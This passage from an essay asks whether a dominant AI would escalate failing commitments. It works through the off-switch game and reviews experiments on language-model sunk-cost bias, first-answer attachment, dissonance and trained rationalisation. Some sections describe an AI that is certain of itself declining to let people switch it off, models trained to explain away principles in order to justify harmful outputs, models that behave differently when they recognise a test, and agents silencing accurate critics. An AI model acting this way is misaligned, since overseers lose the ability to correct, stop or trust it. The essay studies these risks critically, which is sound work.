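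Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took another approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their AI is unsure whether people want what it is about to do. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose that it sees a 70% chance that its policy is worth 20 to people and a 30% chance that it is worth −30. Going ahead is worth

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and stops only bad policies, waiting is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. So the AI prefers to leave the decision to the person, for the same reason that Good's agent looks before deciding.

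People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

14 × (1 − *e*) − 9 × *e* = 14 − 23 × *e*

which is better than going ahead as long as the person is wrong less than about 39% of the time. Now suppose that the AI becomes 95% sure that its policy is good. Going ahead is then worth 17.5, and it should wait only if the person is wrong less than about 7% of the time. If the AI is completely certain, it has nothing to gain from asking anyone.

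Self-trust therefore affects whether people can correct the AI as well as whether it corrects itself. An AI that has become more confident by learning more may be right to wait for people less often, but one that is confident because of a flaw in its original beliefs will behave the same way. It would see the least reason to let people stop it when they most needed to.

It is also unclear whether a corrigible AI could be a singleton. If it cannot stop people from switching it off, it lacks the power to prevent every threat to its supremacy, which Bostrom's definition requires, unless those people count as part of the ruling agency. If it could stop them but chooses not to, they can correct it only as long as it keeps making that choice. Peng Dehuai was in a similar position when he sent Mao his letter, since he could criticize Mao only as long as Mao allowed it.

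## Checking the answer against tests of AI systems

Nobody can test an AI in control of the world, but researchers have run several of the classic experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up human habits of persistence. They sometimes stick with failing plans and first answers, but the evidence that they do so to defend their past decisions is thin and partly contradictory.

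### Staw's task with a model as the executive

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, released in April 2025. In 2,000 runs, the model either chose which division got the first $10 million or read that a predecessor had chosen. It then divided another $20 million after good or bad results. The table shows the average amount that went to the division funded first.

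| Who made the first decision | o4-mini, bad results | o4-mini, good results | Staw's students, bad results | Staw's students, good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | $4.65 million | $14.41 million | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

The model gave most of the money to whichever division had done well. It gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the first decision itself than when it had not, which is the reverse of the human pattern. In the 500 runs where it was responsible for a failure, it never gave the failing division more than $8 million.

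Barkett and colleagues call this rational divestment, which is too generous, since Staw's case doesn't contain enough information to work out the right answer. The small effect of responsibility is also hard to interpret. Only the prompt that made the model responsible included a warning that senior managers were watching closely and that the model's job depended on sound judgement. That warning alone might explain a difference of half a million dollars.

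In a second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. After bad results, it never supported his plan to put more money into the same division. But it supported moving the money out of a failing division only 12.6% of the time, compared with 85.8% for a successful one. This contradicts the first study, where it favoured the successful division. Somebody may have mislabelled the results, but swapping "good" and "bad" would not fix them, because the model would then never have supported reinvesting in a successful division.

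In the third study, two models discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages after the first investment had failed. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 runs when one model decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 runs when they decided as equals.

If this is right, it is the most worrying result in the paper, because people often add a second model in the hope that it will catch the first one's mistakes. But the reported averages are inconsistent. The average share going to one division, Consumer Products, is given as 0.462 with a single decision-maker, 0.992 with two equal decision-makers and 0.487 over all the runs. The two groups are nearly the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The two group figures are identical to the escalation rates, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong column, and the escalation rates may still be correct.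 Barkett and colleagues also count this study among those in which the model decided rationally, but a few paragraphs later they describe the 99.2% escalation rate as perhaps their most concerning finding.

In the last study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed one division for over two decades. The division was in decline, and the executive held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. Across 2,000 runs, the model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

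Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, but they ran no version without the personal ties, so we can't tell how much of the 69% the ties explain. Giving the same executive options in the other division would have been an obvious control. The executive's options in the favored division may also have made supporting it a matter of self-interest, so this tests the cost of reversal at least as much as self-justification. The 2,000 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the model mostly repeated itself. The reported quartiles imply that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter exactly 83.60%.

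The model may simply have been predicting how such a person would act, just as a novelist can write a stubborn general without being stubborn. This possibility matters for explaining the behaviour but much less for its effects, since a company that gave a model this role and a real budget would lose the money either way.

### Recognising the experiment

Language models are trained on text that describes the experiments researchers run on them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested how much this matters by running five classic experiments on gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Some prompts named the experiment, and others described an ordinary task. Some used the textbook version, and others used an invented version with the same structure.

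Bose found no sunk cost effect in any condition. The results were very different for Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which subjects had to say which of three lines matched another after several people had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of Asch's subjects went along with the group. On the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt described an ordinary task, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named Asch's experiment, sometimes after first stating the right answer.

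So a prompt that reveals which famous effect the researcher is looking for can produce that effect. This is another reason to doubt the study of the finance executive, because its prompt included an instruction to weigh the options as a leader confronting sunk costs.

### Dead ends in longer tasks

The most useful evidence on newer models comes from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026). Xiao and Yu gave each model a question about invented people and organisations, a search tool and a limit of 12 calls. Four documents led to the answer, while a separate trail led nowhere. Before the model began, they filled its history with either ten fabricated searches along the dead-end trail or ten searches of similar length through irrelevant documents. They recorded whether the model ever switched to the productive trail.

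After the irrelevant history, eight of the nine models switched every time, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs. After the dead-end history, Qwen3-Next switched in only 23.5% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 85% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 95%, while MiniMax M2.5 still switched every time. The length of the history therefore can't explain the effect.

Self-justification doesn't seem to explain the models' persistence either. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu summarised the same dead-end steps either as the model's own work or as notes from a previous assistant, and detected no difference in how often any model switched course. Qwen3-Next switched 8 percentage points less often when the steps were attributed to the previous assistant, the opposite of what self-justification would produce, but that could be chance.

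Some of this persistence may have been reasonable. The dead-end trail led to an organisation that looked like a possible answer, whereas the irrelevant documents offered no leads. The prompt also asked the model to continue "from where you left off", so a model that followed the trail was arguably doing as it was told. The model also had not really done the earlier work itself. In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu instead steered the model's own first five searches towards the dead end. Many runs ended before the model made another search, but Claude Opus 5 nearly always made one, and it then switched 85% of the time.

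Other studies have found persistence but have not established its cause. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated a task in which people keep pursuing a goal long after a better one is available, and found a similar bias in Qwen3 32B. In 13 of 47 cases analysed in *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, agents kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback.

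An agent that repeats an invalid action may just be failing to use the feedback. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation that doesn't involve pride. Agents that reason one step at a time pick whatever looks best next, which commits them early to short-sighted plans that are hard to recover from. A ruler could get stuck in the same way, and a better planner would avoid it. But a ruler who is defending his reputation might use better planning to defend it more skilfully.

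### Attachment to a first answer

The strongest evidence that ownership matters comes from a simpler task. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave each model advice, said to come from another model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. The researchers showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

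Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its earlier answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, the rates were similar, at 31.3% and 33.2%. The model's greater reluctance to change its own answer is hard to defend as sensible caution, because its earlier answer gives it no new information, and another model's answer should be at least as informative.

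The same model also gave too much weight to opposing advice when its first answer was hidden. Such advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants, while it gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human approval may make models too deferential. A ruler who responded to advice as Gemma did might abandon a good policy because one adviser objected, which is the opposite of Mao's error of ignoring critics who were right.

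Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a related effect in six models that anyone can download. The models expressed up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Labeling a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence. Developers can make this change, but a ruler cannot easily forget that a policy was his.

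These results seem to conflict with those of Xiao and Yu, who found that ownership made no difference. But the tasks differ, with one about sticking to an answer and the other about continuing a search. Xiao and Yu also put both summaries in the opening message and merely described one as the model's own work. If the effect depends on the answer appearing where the model's own words normally go, that description might not trigger it.

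### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the essay version of Festinger's dissonance experiment on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject, and then rated him. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. In a first study of 150 runs, its ratings moved strongly towards the side it had argued.

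That could happen merely because a model's output depends on all the text before it, and a favourable essay makes favourable words more likely. To test this, a second study of 900 runs varied whether the model was told it could freely choose which essay to write or had to write a particular one. Free choice widened the gap between the two sides from about 3.2 standard deviations to 4.2. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain the wider gap.

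Cummins, Elson and Hussey reran the first study in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025) and found that ratings also shifted when the user supplied the essay. That weakens the claim that the model was reconciling its opinions with its own conduct. But they did not rerun the more interesting comparison, between choice and no choice. Lehr and colleagues say in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data invalidate the critics' evidence and that they never claimed GPT-4o was sentient.

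GPT-4o's results fit dissonance theory better than those of the 39-laboratory experiment on people, in which free choice made no significant difference. Perhaps the model was reproducing the result described in psychology textbooks, as gpt-oss-120B did with Asch's result. Running the experiment with an invented politician and unfamiliar wording would help test this.

### Training a model to rationalise

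In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied something closer to ideological self-justification. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs and penalises others, to train versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. For instance, one version learned to recommend immediate payoffs and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then gave each version written principles that required the opposite and asked it to reason through them before answering.

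The more training a model had received, the more often it broke the principles, and the more it twisted them to justify doing so. One model reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. Another model scored, from 1 to 5, how far the reasoning worked backwards from a fixed conclusion. One of the researchers also scored 50 of the examples, matching the model's score exactly on 27 and within one point on 46. A small model checking for violations correctly rejected some answers when it saw them without the reasoning, but approved them after reading it.

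The main version of the prompt somewhat encouraged rationalising, because it had the model give its preferred answer before considering the principles. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, rationalising still usually increased with training, though less smoothly.

The experiment supports the worry that training could give an AI a preference that it then defends with arguments, although none of these models had a failing policy to defend. The model was given the principles but explained them away, much as Stalin could explain any harvest without questioning collective farming. Because the model was small and its training deliberately conflicted with its instructions, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

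### What developers ask of their models

People can stop a failing plan only if they hear that it is failing, so it matters whether a model is supposed to admit its mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and lists honesty and transparency among its other values. It leaves more to the model's judgement in situations that instructions don't cover, but within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight.

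Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more directly with self-trust. It says that because training is imperfect, a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Anthropic asks Claude to own up to its mistakes and voice disagreement openly, but not to undermine people's ability to correct it. Claude is supposed to hold to this however confident it is in its own judgement. That is a sensible answer to the problem in the off-switch game, where an AI that is wrongly certain has no reason to let anyone stop it. But the document describes only what Anthropic wants from its models, and Howe and Carroll's experiment showed that a model can read its principles and still justify violating them.

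### A better test

Like a ruler, an AI agent counts as escalating only if it continues when stopping would have served its task better, so a test needs a task where the researcher can calculate when to stop. The project from the first section would work, since an agent should stop once the chance of success falls below 44%.

Suppose an agent stops when the chance of success falls to 44% if it has spent 10, but continues until the chance falls below 30% if it has spent 100. The agent has escalated, and the researcher can measure by how much. For example, continuing at 31% loses about 12 on average.

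Such a test also needs controls for the other reasons an agent might persist.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Past work contained useful leads | Give a fresh copy the same evidence without the history of spending |
| The agent missed the bad news | Have it state the latest results before it decides |
| The prompt told it to continue | Tell it that it may stop, and score only the outcome |
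| It preferred that option from the start | Assign the first choice at random, then have the agent do the work |
| It recognised the experiment | Use an invented setting, and compare a version that names the experiment |
| It was playing a stubborn character | Run it with no character, and with one tied to the other option |
| Admitting failure would cost it something | Vary whether an admission leads to a penalty |

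The fresh copy of the agent is a control that no experiment on people can match. In separate runs, the researcher should also ask the agent to estimate the odds of success, to find out whether it persists because it has misjudged them or for some other reason.

An agent can look for more evidence and still fail to correct its answer. In Xiao and Yu's tests, a user's wrong suggestion at the start lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, and telling the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis recovered 40 of those points. The same instruction led MiniMax M2.5 to open more of the contrary evidence, but its accuracy fell by a further 10.5 points. A good test should therefore check whether the agent changes its plan as well as whether it reads the contrary evidence.

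None of these experiments gave a model power over its critics. To study what Mao did at Lushan, researchers would need an agent that directs several others and can dismiss them or stop their reports from circulating. Some of those agents would have to report that the lead agent's plan is failing. The researchers could then see whether the lead agent silences accurate critics more often when it made the plan than when it inherited it, and whether the remaining agents start to report only good news.

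### From a tested model to a singleton

Results from even a well-designed test would apply only to the models tested, under similar conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have already released stronger models than those Xiao and Yu used. A singleton might be trained quite differently, and its policies could run for decades instead of 12 searches.

Power is harder still to simulate. People can retrain today's models or switch them off, so a model may admit failure partly because training rewarded it for satisfying those people. An AI that no longer answered to anyone might or might not keep admitting failure. Researchers can tell a model that it rules the world, but then they are again studying how it plays a character, and it may detect that it is in a test. They cannot test this by giving it real control, because they could not take that control back if the result were bad.

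A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model conceals failures when little is at stake, people have a reason not to trust it with more power, but a model that reports them faithfully may do so only while somebody else is in charge.
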